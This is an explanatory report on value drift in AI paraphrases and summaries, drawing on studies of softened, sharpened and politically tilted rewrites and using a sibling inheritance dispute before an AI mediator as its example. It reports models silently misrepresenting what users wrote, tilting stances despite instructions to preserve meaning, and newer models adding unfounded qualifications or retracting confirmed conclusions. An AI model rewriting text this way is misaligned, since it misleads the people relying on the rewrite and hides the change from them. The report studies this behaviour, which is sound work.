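# How language models change the values in moral statements they paraphrase or summarize

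## What a moral statement contains and what a rewrite can change

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to write responses to what a user types. Many people use language models to paraphrase or summarize existing writing. In a paraphrase, the model restates a passage in other words at roughly the same length, and the user expects the meaning to stay the same. A summary is shorter than its source, so the model has to leave something out, and what it keeps determines what the next reader learns. If the passage is a judgment about right and wrong, a paraphrase or summary can make the judgment milder or harsher, shift it towards another side, or base it on a different value.

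The alteration matters more when somebody has to act on the rewritten text without having seen the original. This could happen in mediation, where a neutral person helps the parties to a dispute reach a settlement they can both accept. An AI mediator is a language model that reads each party's statement and proposes a settlement or guides the parties towards one. *LLMediator* (2023) describes a prototype chat page on which two people discuss their dispute while a model drafts messages for the mediator. Its designers left open the possibility that the model might one day intervene by itself. *Robots in the Middle* (2024) uses the same framework to compare mediators' messages written by people with messages written by models.

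The LLMediator prototype can also suggest calmer wordings for inflammatory messages. A sanitizing paraphraser is a second model that instead rewrites every submission before it reaches the mediator, to remove manipulation, abuse and hidden instructions, so the mediator never sees a party's own words.

### The siblings' house

In this invented example, two siblings dispute a house. One of them writes: "My brother abandoned our father. I nursed him for three years. Splitting the house equally would be shameful; a son owes his father that duty." A model rewrites this for a mediator: "One sibling provided most of the care and feels an equal division may not reflect this contribution."

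On a quick reading the second version is a polite form of the first. Taken apart, it keeps very little.

| Part of the statement | What the sibling wrote | What the model returned |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Against an equal split | Against an equal split, tentatively |
| Strength of the verdict | "shameful" | "may not reflect" |
| Value appealed to | A son's duty to his father | Return in proportion to contribution |
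| Words that describe and judge at once | "abandoned" | None |
| Person held responsible | The brother | Nobody |
| Claim asserted or reported | Asserted | Reported as what one sibling "feels" |

A rewrite can change one of these parts without changing the others. "Splitting the house equally would be a little unfair to our father's memory" keeps the verdict and the assertion but lowers the strength. "Splitting the house equally would be shameful, since I did all the work" is as strong as the original but appeals to a different value. In the model's version, a single phrase often makes several changes at once. "May not reflect this contribution" lowers the strength twice, because "may" turns a certainty into a possibility and "not reflect" is a milder complaint than "shameful". It also introduces the idea of payment for work, which the sibling never mentioned.

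The rewrite also changes a fact. It turns three years of nursing into "most of the care", which suggests that the brother provided the rest, though the sibling did not write that. A mediator who reads only the rewrite would probably start by assuming that both children helped, one more than the other.

*The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar breakdown to real texts. It contains 11,503 short German passages with morally loaded words, from sources such as parliamentary debates, court reports and letters to the editor. Annotators looked for moralizations, meaning arguments that invoke a moral value to support a demand, and in each one marked the value, the demand and the people involved. About 47% of the demands were implicit, so the annotators had to write them out themselves. For example, they turned a remark that women still earn less than men into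 a call for equal pay. The sibling's demand is also implicit. The sibling rejects equal halves without saying whether they want a larger share or the whole house, so a model that rewrites the statement has to guess or stay vague.

Becker and colleagues used four roles for the people in a passage: whoever makes the demand, whoever should carry it out, whoever would gain and whoever would lose. The sibling who nursed the father makes the demand and would gain; the brother would lose. None of these roles marks a person as at fault for something already done, so responsibility has its own row in the table above. A rewrite could keep the fact that the brother stands to lose half a house but omit the blame placed on him.

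The corpus also makes a distinction similar to the one in the last row, between assertion and report. A passage can be full of moral vocabulary without arguing for anything. The researchers contrast a complaint that a mayor keeps silent about child poverty with a note that some researchers collected data on child poverty; only the complaint is a moralization. Two annotators sorted each passage independently, and their agreement was 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good for this kind of task, but readers can still disagree about some passages. Adding "One sibling feels" makes a moral statement more like a report, so a mediator can accept that the sibling feels this way without asking whether the sibling is right.

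### Why "abandoned" has no neutral equivalent

It is hard to say which facts "abandoned" stands for, even though removing it looks like the most harmless of the edits. The word is plainly an accusation, and a mediator might prefer to hear the facts first.

Philosophers distinguish thin moral words from thick ones. Thin words such as "wrong" or "ought" evaluate an act but tell us little else about it, while thick words such as "cruel", "selfish" or "betray" both evaluate and describe. The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in 1985. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* contrasts "murder" with "killing", since someone who calls an act murder has already judged it. "Abandoned" is also thick when its object is a father in need of nursing, though one can abandon a car without blame. It describes the brother as having left or stayed away from someone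 who depended on him, and it condemns him for that.

A paraphraser looking for a neutral substitute for "abandoned" might try "moved away", "rarely visited" or "left the nursing to a sibling". But these phrases also fit cases that nobody would call abandonment, such as when the army posted the son abroad or his father had thrown him out. Adding "without good reason" would exclude those cases, but it would also put the moral judgment back into the sentence.

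John McDowell developed this difficulty into the disentangling argument. He thought that an outsider who doesn't grasp the point of the evaluation in a thick word can't apply the word correctly to new cases, because the outsider can't see what the cases have in common. But if the word split into a neutral description, which fixes the cases it covers, and a separate verdict on those cases, the outsider could apply it correctly by learning the description alone. If McDowell is right, no neutral description picks out exactly the acts that count as abandoning one's father.

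R. M. Hare disagreed. He held that a purely descriptive sense is always possible, even where the language has no separate word for it, and that speakers can signal it with scare quotes or tone of voice. An outsider could then learn to use the word from ordinary similarities between cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* describes an intermediate proposal by Stephan Burton, on which "selfish" means roughly "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first." The two components are then distinct, but the descriptive one does not by itself determine which acts are selfish, so McDowell's argument does not count against the proposal. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, also questions the diagnosis, arguing that general factors with no special connection to evaluation can explain why no neutral description seems to capture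 what evaluative words apply to.

On both Hare's view and McDowell's, a model that uses a neutral substitute drops the condemnation, so the mediator receives less than the sibling wrote. They disagree only about whether the substitute can still cover the same acts, as Hare holds. The only substitutes that come close are themselves evaluative, such as "did not give our father the care a son owes him".

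### Tone, claim and drift

Much of the evidence depends on the distinction between a change of tone, which affects how heated or courteous a text is, and a change of claim, which affects what its author has committed themselves to. This version of the sibling's statement changes the tone: "My brother did not give our father the care a son owes him. I nursed our father for three years. Dividing the house equally would be a serious wrong." It is calmer than the original, and a mediator would find it easier to read aloud to the brother. It keeps the verdict, the duty and the blame, and the sibling could probably sign it. The model's version changes the claim, since someone could accept every word of it and still hold that the brother did nothing wrong.

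The line between changing a claim and changing its tone is not always this clear. Some philosophers think that a word like "rude" or "courageous" has no evaluation in its meaning, and that people merely tend to use it to praise or blame. Simon Blackburn calls such terms loaded words. On that account, replacing "abandoned" with "moved away" is closer to a change of tone than it would be for McDowell. A practical test is to ask what a reader could no longer work out from the new text. A reader of "one sibling provided most of the care" cannot tell that the writer accuses the brother of failing in a duty, so by that test the claim has changed, whichever theory of the word is correct.

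In this report, value drift is a systematic difference between the values expressed in a text and those expressed in its paraphrase or summary. Elsewhere, the term often means a change over time in the values of a person or an AI system. Here it describes only texts and implies nothing about the rewriting model's own values.

The word "systematic" excludes random error from the definition of drift. Suppose a researcher scores statements about equal division from −2 (strongly against) to +2 (strongly in favour). If *s* is the score of an original and *s′* the score of its rewrite, the shift is *d* = *s′* − *s*. The sibling's statement might go from −2 to −1, a shift of +1. This single result shows what drift could look like but can't establish it, because the same model might return −2 on a second attempt and overstate the next person's view. Random errors like these average out to about zero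 over many rewrites, while drift remains.

An average can also hide real changes. If fifty originals are at −2 and fifty at +2, and every rewrite moves one step closer to the middle, the average shift is zero even though every statement has lost half its strength. Detecting this requires measuring the shift separately for each side. If both sides move towards the middle, the model is softening views, but if both move towards the same pole, it has a political tilt. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) estimates such one-way shifts, which appeared even though the models were instructed to preserve the meaning.

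A closely related measure comes from *Stance Drift* (2026). It divides a message into a proposition and a stance towards it, and records the stance in fixed steps, as a questionnaire does with "agree" and "disagree strongly". Stance drift is any change of step that the AI introduces between sender and receiver. In the paper's example, agreement that the use of AI should be abandoned turns into disagreement. The measure is easy to apply and catches such reversals. For the siblings, the proposition would be that the house should go in equal shares, and the stance would weaken from strong disagreement to disagreement, or perhaps not change. The measure misses the brother's fault and the son's duty. Value drift includes both but, unlike stance drift, leaves out one-off mistakes.

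### Sorting the values

To compare the values in two texts, researchers need a list of values. They usually take it from moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph formulated in 2004 to explain why similar moral themes recur across cultures. The theory has five pairs, each made up of a virtue and its opposite. The descriptions below follow *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, a study of the Dutch versions of two tests built on the theory.

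- Care/harm: preventing harm to others.
- Fairness/cheating: avoiding unfair treatment and upholding justice and rights.
- Loyalty/betrayal: meeting the obligations of belonging to a group, including self-sacrifice.
- Authority/subversion: respecting tradition, social order and the duties of a hierarchy.
- Purity/degradation, also known as sanctity: avoiding physical or spiritual contamination.

*Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* reviews objections to the theory as an account of morality. Some critics doubt that the evidence supports five separate foundations, since two factors sometimes fit the data adequately. Others argue that some foundations are aspects of political attitudes such as authoritarianism, or that all of them are variations on one simpler moral understanding. Haidt later proposed a sixth pair, liberty/oppression,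 and Becker and colleagues labelled their corpus with all six.

Researchers still use the theory to label text, where a workable set of categories may be enough. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) reviews the many datasets and word lists built on it. *Exploring LLMs' Ability to Spontaneously and Conditionally Modify Moral Expressions* (Greco, La Cava and colleagues, 2025) applied the theory to rewriting and found that the amount of alteration across 12 models varied with the task and the prompt.

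In the siblings' case, the labels show a change that a stance score does not. "A son owes his father that duty" belongs under authority, and arguably under loyalty too, while "reflect this contribution" belongs under fairness. Zangari and colleagues describe care and fairness as the individualizing foundations and the other three as the binding ones, so the model has moved the argument from what a family member owes to what an individual has earned. Such shifts may be hard to measure across many texts, because binding values can be rare in them. In the German corpus, authority made up 3% of the value labels and subversion 2%, compared with 16% for care and 22% for harm.

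The labelling can also go wrong. The oldest method counts words from a dictionary that has a separate list for each foundation. But *MFTCXplain* (2025) cites earlier research which found that the link between people's explicitly moral words and their moral concerns was inconsistent across foundations. Zangari and colleagues add that word lists often miss moral judgments that depend on context. A program that counts words could well score the model's sentence about the house as an appeal to compassion because it contains the word "care", even though the word is there only to record who did the work.

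## Softer or stronger: changes in how firmly a view is stated

In the invented example, the sibling called an equal division of the house "shameful", and the model rewrote this as "may not reflect" a contribution. This rewrite softens the moral judgment by stating it less strongly than the original did. A rewrite can also sharpen a judgment by making the author seem more certain or more extreme than they were. Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether language models soften or sharpen views. In one, people who relied heavily on a model wrote more essays that took no side, while in the other, people who used a model came across as more opinionated.

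### Neutral essays

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without a model and let the other 55 use GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, however they liked. Of those 55, 28 said the model wrote little or none of their essay (under 40% of the text), and the researchers checked this against the chat transcripts. The other 27 were heavy users. A language model, used in place of human raters, then classified each essay as answering yes, answering no or staying neutral.

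Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among the heavy users than in the group without a model. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the control group's essays had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been neutral.

The researchers assigned access to the model at random, but participants chose how heavily to use it. People with no firm opinion about money and happiness may be more willing to let a model write their essay, and their essays would have been more neutral anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, but it would also dilute any effect, because 12 of the 55 refused to generate their essay with the model. The heavy users did report that their essays were less in their own voice, which suggests that the model changed something. But a change in voice isn't necessarily a change in opinion, and these participants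 had no earlier drafts to compare with their essays.

The second experiment uses 86 essays that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, arguing for or against self-driving cars. Each student revised their essay after receiving an expert's comments. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the same comments to three models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) with five kinds of instruction: revise the essay generally, make minimal edits, correct the grammar, complete the essay from its first paragraph, or expand it. They could then compare each model's revision with the student's own.

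The researchers measured the changes by converting every draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that acts as a position on a map, with texts of similar meaning close together. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in many different directions, while the models' revisions moved them much further, in nearly the same direction, to an area with no human essays. The researchers report large shifts even when they asked the models only to correct grammar.

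That last result is weaker than it sounds. The models asked to correct grammar also received the expert's comments, which covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording. Without the comments, the shift fell by about two thirds, from 0.033 to 0.012 for Gemini and from 0.042 to 0.013 for GPT-5-mini. The "minimal" prompt also asked for more than minimal edits, since it told the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length. A user who pastes in a text and asks only for grammar corrections should probably expect a much smaller change than the headline finding suggests.

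Some of the edits changed the students' conclusions. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude Haiku, given the grammar instruction, made this conclusion firmer by dropping "perhaps", but softened it by adding that the country would be unready only until it could introduce the cars efficiently. It also contradicted the student by reversing the comparison, so that the drawbacks no longer outweighed the benefits. GPT-5-mini made another essay firmer by cutting the student's concession that both sides make valid points and writing that "a careful assessment shows" that the benefits outweigh the risks.

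These are selected examples, and the researchers don't count how many conclusions changed. They describe the common direction of the edits as support for self-driving cars, which is not a neutral position. So the finding that models neutralize opinions rests on the essays about money. If anything, some of the edits in the editing experiment made views firmer.

### More opinionated paragraphs

The evidence for sharpening is larger and comes from a better-designed study. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) gave 1,501 writers in the United Kingdom three political proposals each from a list of 100, balanced between left and right. For each proposal, the writer rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three models (Claude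 Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o) then wrote its own paragraph from just one of these inputs.

The writers could edit the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion. They edited it only 23% of the time, and most of their edits were minor. In 63% of cases they preferred the model's version to their own. A separate group of 10,017 readers, who did not know a model was involved, rated both kinds of paragraph on 29 dimensions, including the writer's political stance and likely income. Because the researchers compared two paragraphs from the same person on the same proposal, self-selection can't explain the differences, though it might explain those in the essays on money.

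With AI, writers seemed more extreme in their opinions (by 4.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100), more confident (by 7.8 points), and slightly less open to changing their minds. But they also seemed less angry (by 3.7 points), less disgusted (by 3.5), and much more hopeful and optimistic. All three models shifted the ratings in the same direction on nearly every measure.

The distortion was smaller when the model received the writer's full paragraph. Averaged over the 20 dimensions with a 0–100 scale, it was 10.5 points when the model had only the agreement rating and 10.2 when it had the bullet points. With the full paragraph, the average was 6.0 if the prompt said "improve" and 4.8 if it said "rewrite". Rewriting a full text is closest to what a sanitizing paraphraser would do with a party's submission, and it produced less than half as much distortion as working from a bare rating. These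 averages also include qualities such as clarity and friendliness, so they don't show how much of the extra extremity remained in the rewritten paragraphs.

The increase in confidence was uneven. Writers at the 10th percentile for how confident their own paragraphs made them seem gained 18.3 points, while those at the 90th percentile gained 2.6. Some of this gap may be chance, because a paragraph that readers happened to underrate has more room to rise. But the ratings also bunched together overall, which suggests that they really did converge on a fairly high level of confidence. If such a model rewrote the statements of both parties to a dispute, the hesitant one would gain much more apparent certainty than the assured one. That could be fair if the hesitation came from poor writing, but if it came from real doubt, the rewrite would hide doubt that a mediator ought to know about.

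Röttger and colleagues asked writers about themselves, compared the answers with readers' impressions of them, and found that the impressions were less accurate when the writer had used AI. This counts against one possible defence of the models, that they express what people think better than people can themselves. About half of the writers who preferred the AI version gave this as their reason.

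### Where the two results part

In Röttger and colleagues' data, distortion was greatest when the model received only a number from 0 to 100 and had to write the whole paragraph. This counts against the idea that the studies differ because models neutralize views when they write a whole text and sharpen them when they edit one.

The difference may be better explained by whether the model was told which side the writer was on. In the British study it always was, because even a bare rating states a position. Heavy users in the American study could ask for an essay about money and happiness without giving their own view, in which case the model had no stated position to work from. Neither study varied this directly, so the explanation is an inference from their designs. If it is right, the sharpening result is more relevant to mediation, because a submission always states a side.

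The questions also differ. "It depends" is a good answer to whether money leads to happiness, and a model could give it without any tendency to avoid taking sides. It is a poorer answer to whether the United Kingdom should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory for all eligible citizens, one of the proposals on the British list. A 100-point scale can also show a firm essay becoming firmer, which sorting essays into yes, no and neutral can't. The average could have risen by 4.5 points even if some paragraphs moved to the middle, as long as more moved outwards.

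Differences between models probably matter less. The American participants used GPT-4o-mini, which is smaller than any model in the British study, but the British study's models came from three companies and still gave similar results.

The studies' findings on emotion also seem to conflict. Abdulhai and colleagues used a dictionary that links words to feelings to count emotional words in the essays about cars. When making general revisions, the models raised the density of positive words by 37–54% and of negative words by 24–38%, while the students' own revisions typically changed any category by less than 5%. The British readers, however, saw less anger in the AI versions. Both findings can be true because an essay can contain more negative words and still sound calmer. Words like "crash" and "harm" will probably count as negative even in the most detached sentence, whereas readers judge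 how the writer seems to feel.

### How a text loses anger and gains certainty

A model that tidies a passage can delete both the words that express anger and the words that express doubt. Insults, exclamations and accusations express most of the anger in a text, while phrases such as "I think", "probably" and "it seems to me" express the doubt.

Suppose the sibling had written a messier draft: "I'm furious with him. I think he probably couldn't be bothered with Dad, and an equal split seems wrong to me." A model might return: "He did not help to care for our father. An equal split would be unfair." This version drops the fury, but it also drops "I think", "probably", "seems" and "to me". The statement has perhaps moved from −1 to −2 on the scale from −2 to +2, yet a mediator would find it more temperate, and somebody who checked only the tone would conclude that the model had softened it.

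An impersonal style makes this more likely. In the essays about cars, the models' general revisions cut pronouns by 40–60%, and hedges like "I think" disappear along with their "I". In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), a study of personal narratives, rewriting made the narration more distant and removed causal connectives, the words that mark one thing as the reason for another. This happened whether the prompt said "improve" or only "rewrite". For the siblings, a rewrite could keep the conclusion about the house but lose its link to the years of nursing.

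The loss of offensive language is the best-measured part of the process. Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025), in *What's Taboo for You?*, collected 599 sensitive expressions, many of them racist, homophobic, transphobic or misogynistic slurs, and found 23,347 sentences containing them. They gave each sentence to GPT-4o-mini three times with only the instruction to paraphrase it.

Ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics then classified a sample of originals and paraphrases, without knowing which was which, as 1 (formal or polite), 2 (informal), 3 (derogatory) or 4 (taboo). For each class of original, the researchers calculated the average change in number from original to paraphrase. A negative average means that paraphrasing made the sentences less offensive.

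| Class of the original | Average shift | Paraphrases that stayed in the class |
|---|---|---|
| Formal or polite | +0.16 | 87.1% |
| Informal | −0.38 | 51.8% |
| Derogatory | −0.87 | 37.9% |
| Taboo | −1.7 | 15.6% |

Some movement of this kind would occur even if the model changed nothing, because a sentence in the top class can only fall and one in the bottom class can only rise. But random errors by the annotators would move about as many sentences from "informal" to "taboo" as from "taboo" to "informal". Ferrara and colleagues tested this balance statistically and found that clearly more sentences moved towards the polite end than away from it.

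The model refused only 232 of 70,041 requests, about 0.3%. It paraphrased the rest, usually with no sign to the user that it had toned the sentence down. Automatic checks did not reliably detect the change either. Six other language models classified the same sentences, and some of them measured far less change than the linguists did. Qwen 2.5 measured an average shift of only −0.60 for sentences it had itself classed as taboo.

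The study covers one model and measures offensiveness, not stance. In one of its examples, the paraphrase replaces a slur for a gay man with "individual" but keeps the speaker's question about HIV. In a moral complaint, though, the insult is often part of the accusation. If the sibling wrote "my selfish pig of a brother" and the model returned "my brother", the mediator would not learn that the sibling thinks the brother is selfish.

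Models also soften the emotion in a text when their task is something other than paraphrasing or summarizing. In *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models* (2025), models continued or answered posts from Reddit and Twitter, and much of the negative emotion became neutral or positive. When Google's model Gemma continued angry Reddit comments, only 34% of the continuations were also angry. A reply doesn't have to match the mood of the post it answers, so this is evidence of the models' habits more than of their faithfulness.

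### Hedges removed and hedges added

Hedging is the addition of words such as "may" and "feels", as in the sibling's rewritten statement. The most direct measurement of how rewriting affects hedges is by Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. They define a change in certainty as the rewrite's value minus the original's, like the shift *d* in stance. Scoring each text's certainty separately proved too crude, so they had a model compare the two versions, without labels and in both orders, and choose which stated the main finding with greater certainty.

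To check the judge, 129 people compared 240 pairs. They often disagreed, with an agreement score of about 0.25 on a scale like that of Cohen's kappa. The judge's verdicts still correlated better with the group's average opinion (0.47) than a typical individual's did (0.34). Its verdicts are therefore reasonable over many texts, though unreliable for any single one.

Five models paraphrased sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, rewrote the scientific ones as news and simplified the medical ones for patients. When they were asked only to paraphrase scientific findings, between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases differed in certainty from the original. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, but GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 did both about equally often on the scientific sentences. On the medical sentences, Llama 3.3 lowered certainty more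 often than it raised it.

The effect depended heavily on how certain the source was. Four of the five models strengthened between 50% and 75% of the tentative scientific sentences but weakened only 20% to 50% of the confident ones. This resembles the British study, where unconfident writers gained the most. Repeated paraphrasing can add to the effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of medical sentences in 20% of cases after one paraphrase, and in 40% after it had paraphrased its own output five times. In the scientific sentences, however, nearly all the change came with the first rewrite.

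An explicit instruction to preserve certainty brought increases and decreases close to balance, but around 40% of the rewritten sentences still differed in certainty from their sources. In the terms used earlier, the instruction removed most of the drift but left the random error, so an individual party's statement could still be misrepresented.

Summaries can also strengthen a claim by extending it to more cases, which is not quite the same as removing a "may". In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), models' summaries were about twice as likely as the original abstracts to contain conclusions that went beyond the people or conditions studied.

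None of these texts is a moral statement, and that could matter. "Splitting the house equally would be shameful" contains no hedge to remove, so a model has more room to weaken it than to make it more certain. There is plenty of room to make "I suppose an equal split might be a bit unfair" firmer. On this evidence, parties who express doubt are at greater risk of having their views made firmer.

Belem and colleagues also tested larger versions of some models on news rewriting. The full-sized GPT-5.4, a more recent model, changed the level of certainty in 46.1% of cases. It raised certainty in 15.1% of cases and, by subtraction, lowered it in 31%, about twice as often. On medical paraphrases, the same model still raised certainty in most of the cases where it changed it.

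*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) documents a stronger version of the same habit. When asked to revise a scientific paper so that it will hold up under review, GPT models from GPT-5.5 onwards add clearly more qualifications that have no basis in the material they received. GPT-6 Astra adds the most, and it begins to retract conclusions that the paper's authors had confirmed. The task may explain part of this, since a request to make a paper survive review invites caution. But the comparison models rarely withdrew a claim, which suggests that the tendency also depends on the model. Röttger and colleagues ran their main study in mid-2025 with the models of that time, and a newer model might make the same writers sound less sure.

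A check that only compares verdicts can miss changes in how firmly they are stated. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra rewrote comments from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The model had to make each comment more receptive without changing its judgment, and a second model checked that the verdict had stayed the same. Under the rules of that check, a softer version of "you are at fault" counts as the same verdict, and added hedging alone does not count as a change. These rules suit a study of tone, but a test for value drift that used them would miss a good deal of softening, possibly including the rewrite of "shameful" as "may not reflect".

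### How readers respond to firmness

Firmer wording would matter little if readers didn't notice it. Röttger and colleagues tested whether they do, using new readers and paragraphs from their main study. Half the paragraphs came from pairs in which AI had distorted readers' impressions a lot, and half from pairs in which it had distorted them little. In every pair, the model had worked from the writer's bullet points.

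In one experiment, 802 readers played a trust game. In each round, each reader received 20 pence and decided how much to pass to the writer of a paragraph. They knew the writer would receive three times that amount and could return some of it, so passing more meant trusting the writer more. Readers passed 1.56 pence more to writers who had used AI. The difference was 0.58 pence where distortion was low and 2.49 pence where it was high.

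In the other experiment, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposal before and after reading a paragraph about it. Paragraphs written with AI moved readers 1.41 points further towards the position argued than paragraphs written without it. The advantage was 2.87 points when distortion was high and not significant when distortion was low.

The researchers conclude that trust and persuasion depend on the distortion, not on the use of AI itself. But the quality of the writers' own paragraphs may instead explain the result. The researchers sorted existing pairs by distortion instead of varying it at random, and their main study had found that AI distorted impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak. Many of the high-distortion pairs therefore probably matched a polished paragraph with a poor one that would have persuaded few people anyway. The distortion score also averages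 20 impressions, including clarity and informativeness, so the experiments can't show that seeming extreme or confident makes a paragraph more persuasive.

An AI mediator is a language model, so its response to firmness matters as much as a person's. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Style over Substance?* using 504 scientific papers. They instructed Claude Opus 5 to write a confident and a hesitant version of each paper without changing the scientific content, and six other models reviewed both versions. The confident version got the higher score 1.3 to 7 times as often as the hesitant one, depending on the reviewing model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their hesitant one.

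Most of this looks like a penalty for hedging. The hesitant versions contained 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the original papers and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six models scored the hesitant versions lower than the originals, but only two scored the confident versions higher. Adding hedges alone to the confident versions lowered their scores from all three models used in that test.

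In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, by contrast, AI reviewers gave higher scores to rewrites that added qualifications addressing reviewers' concerns, and lower scores once the qualifications were removed. Human readers, however, found the qualified rewrites harder to read. The difference may be that a qualification answering a specific objection makes a paper look careful, while scattered uses of "may" and "appears" only make it look weak. If mediating models respond similarly, "one sibling feels" would hurt that sibling's case more than a precise concession, such as admitting that the brother paid some of the bills.

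### Training on human ratings

Both research teams suspect that the way developers train the models causes these changes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two responses. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the language model until its responses score well. If people tend to choose confident and pleasant prose, the model will learn to write it, and may do so even when the user has asked only for a paraphrase. Röttger and colleagues consider this the most likely source of the distortions they measured. Abdulhai and colleagues offer it only as a possible reason why the models' revisions contain more emotional and more analytical words.

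Earlier work on how models answer questions gives the idea some support. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that models with this training used more expressions that strengthen a claim than expressions that weaken it, while models without it did the opposite. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that every reward model tested favoured responses that expressed high confidence, some much more than others. The British writers also behaved as the explanation predicts. They usually preferred the AI version, but less often when the researchers selected paragraphs that distorted their stance less.

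In *Relying on the Unreliable*, human raters disliked expressed uncertainty, but they did not favour added emphasis. Strengthening expressions were slightly more common in the responses they rejected. The reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and statements with added emphasis only 0.82. Training on such ratings should therefore teach a model to turn "may cause" into "causes", but not into "definitely causes". This fits an example from Belem and colleagues, in which a model paraphrased a radiologist's possible explanation as a definite one.

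The argument has a gap because answering a question and paraphrasing a text are different tasks. As Belem and colleagues point out, the earlier studies did not look at rewriting that is supposed to preserve meaning, so they can't establish what causes changes in it. A convincing test would compare how one model paraphrases the same statements before and after this training. Ferrara and colleagues likewise attribute the loss of offensive language to training that steers models away from harmful output, but they had no version of GPT-4o-mini without that training for comparison.

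Belem and colleagues considered two other explanations. One was that models strengthen claims they already agree with, but the models' stated beliefs about each scientific finding had no meaningful relation to the changes in certainty. The other, which the researchers did not test, was that models may have learned the conventions of different kinds of writing during pretraining, before anyone rated their responses. Science journalism tends to drop hedges and radiology reports tend to keep them, which would help explain why certainty changed less in the medical sentences.

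Two of the findings above are also hard to explain by raters' preferences alone. A preference for confident prose would not lead us to expect neutral essays about money. A preference for pleasant prose might, since an essay that takes no side offends nobody, but if raters' preferences can explain both firmer and more neutral rewrites, we can't use them to predict which a given rewrite will be. The unfounded qualifications from recent GPT models are even harder to explain this way. If OpenAI still trains these models on human ratings, either the raters have begun to reward caution or some other part of the training produces it.

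## Political tilt in rewritten statements

A political tilt in a model's rewrites favours one side of an argument, so a reader who sees only the rewrites will overestimate how much support that side has. A model that makes everyone sound more certain also distorts what people said, but it treats both sides alike.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, by Stratis Tsirtsis and four colleagues, is the most direct test of whether language models introduce a political tilt when they rewrite statements. The researchers had in mind tools like the LinkedIn feature that for more than two years offered to improve users' posts. Their experiment is also relevant to a sanitizing paraphraser, because the models rewrote other people's text.

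### How the experiment measured tilt

The texts came from two existing collections in which people had labelled each item as for or against something. One contains single sentences from the internet arguing about eight topics, including gun control, the death penalty and nuclear energy, and the models turned each sentence into a social media post. The other contains Twitter posts on six topics, including feminism, atheism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and the models rewrote each post to improve it. Abortion appears in both collections, so there are 13 topics in all.

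Eight of the nine models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. The ninth is GPT-5.6 Luna, a proprietary OpenAI model. Every model had a standing instruction to make posts clear and concise "while keeping the user's voice and meaning". For each Twitter post, the user made three separate requests, asking the model to improve the post, make it more engaging, or write a more polished version. Each model answered each request five times, producing 15 rewrites per post. Asking for a more engaging post invites bigger changes than asking for a paraphrase, so the results may overstate the tilt of a model asked only to paraphrase.

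The researchers scored the stance of every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), using five classifiers that were each built on a different embedding model. Embeddings are positions on a map of meaning, which Abdulhai and colleagues also used. For each topic, a classifier averages the positions of all the human texts labelled "in favour" to get one reference point, and of all those labelled "against" to get another. The closer a new text is to the first point compared with the second, the closer its score is to 1. The final score gives more weight to the more accurate classifiers.

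The bias of a rewrite is β = *y* − *x*, where *x* is the original's score and *y* is the rewrite's. This is the shift *d* from the siblings' example, on a different scale. Suppose rewriting moves a post in favour of gun control from 0.80 to 0.90 and a post against it from 0.20 to 0.26. The biases are +0.10 and +0.06, and the tilt is their average, +0.08. If the second post had moved from 0.20 to 0.10 instead, the average would be zero, because the model would have made both posts more extreme by the same amount in opposite directions.

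Tsirtsis and colleagues estimated the average bias for each topic with a regression, because the 15 rewrites of one post resemble each other and a plain average over thousands of rewrites would look more precise than it is. The regression gives every post and every request its own adjustment. It also includes a term for the side the original took, which allows posts by supporters and opponents to shift by different amounts. The intercept is the average bias. Its 95% credible interval is a range that contains the true average with 95% probability if the regression's assumptions hold. The researchers call a bias significant when this range excludes zero.

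### Which way the posts moved

Google's Gemma 3 12B had a significant bias on all six Twitter topics, moving posts towards "against" on atheism and towards "in favour" on the other five. The other models gave similar results on both collections, except for a few combinations of model and topic where the bias was not significant. The research team's own summary, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026), lists gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism among the positions the models favoured, and atheism and the death penalty among those they pushed against.

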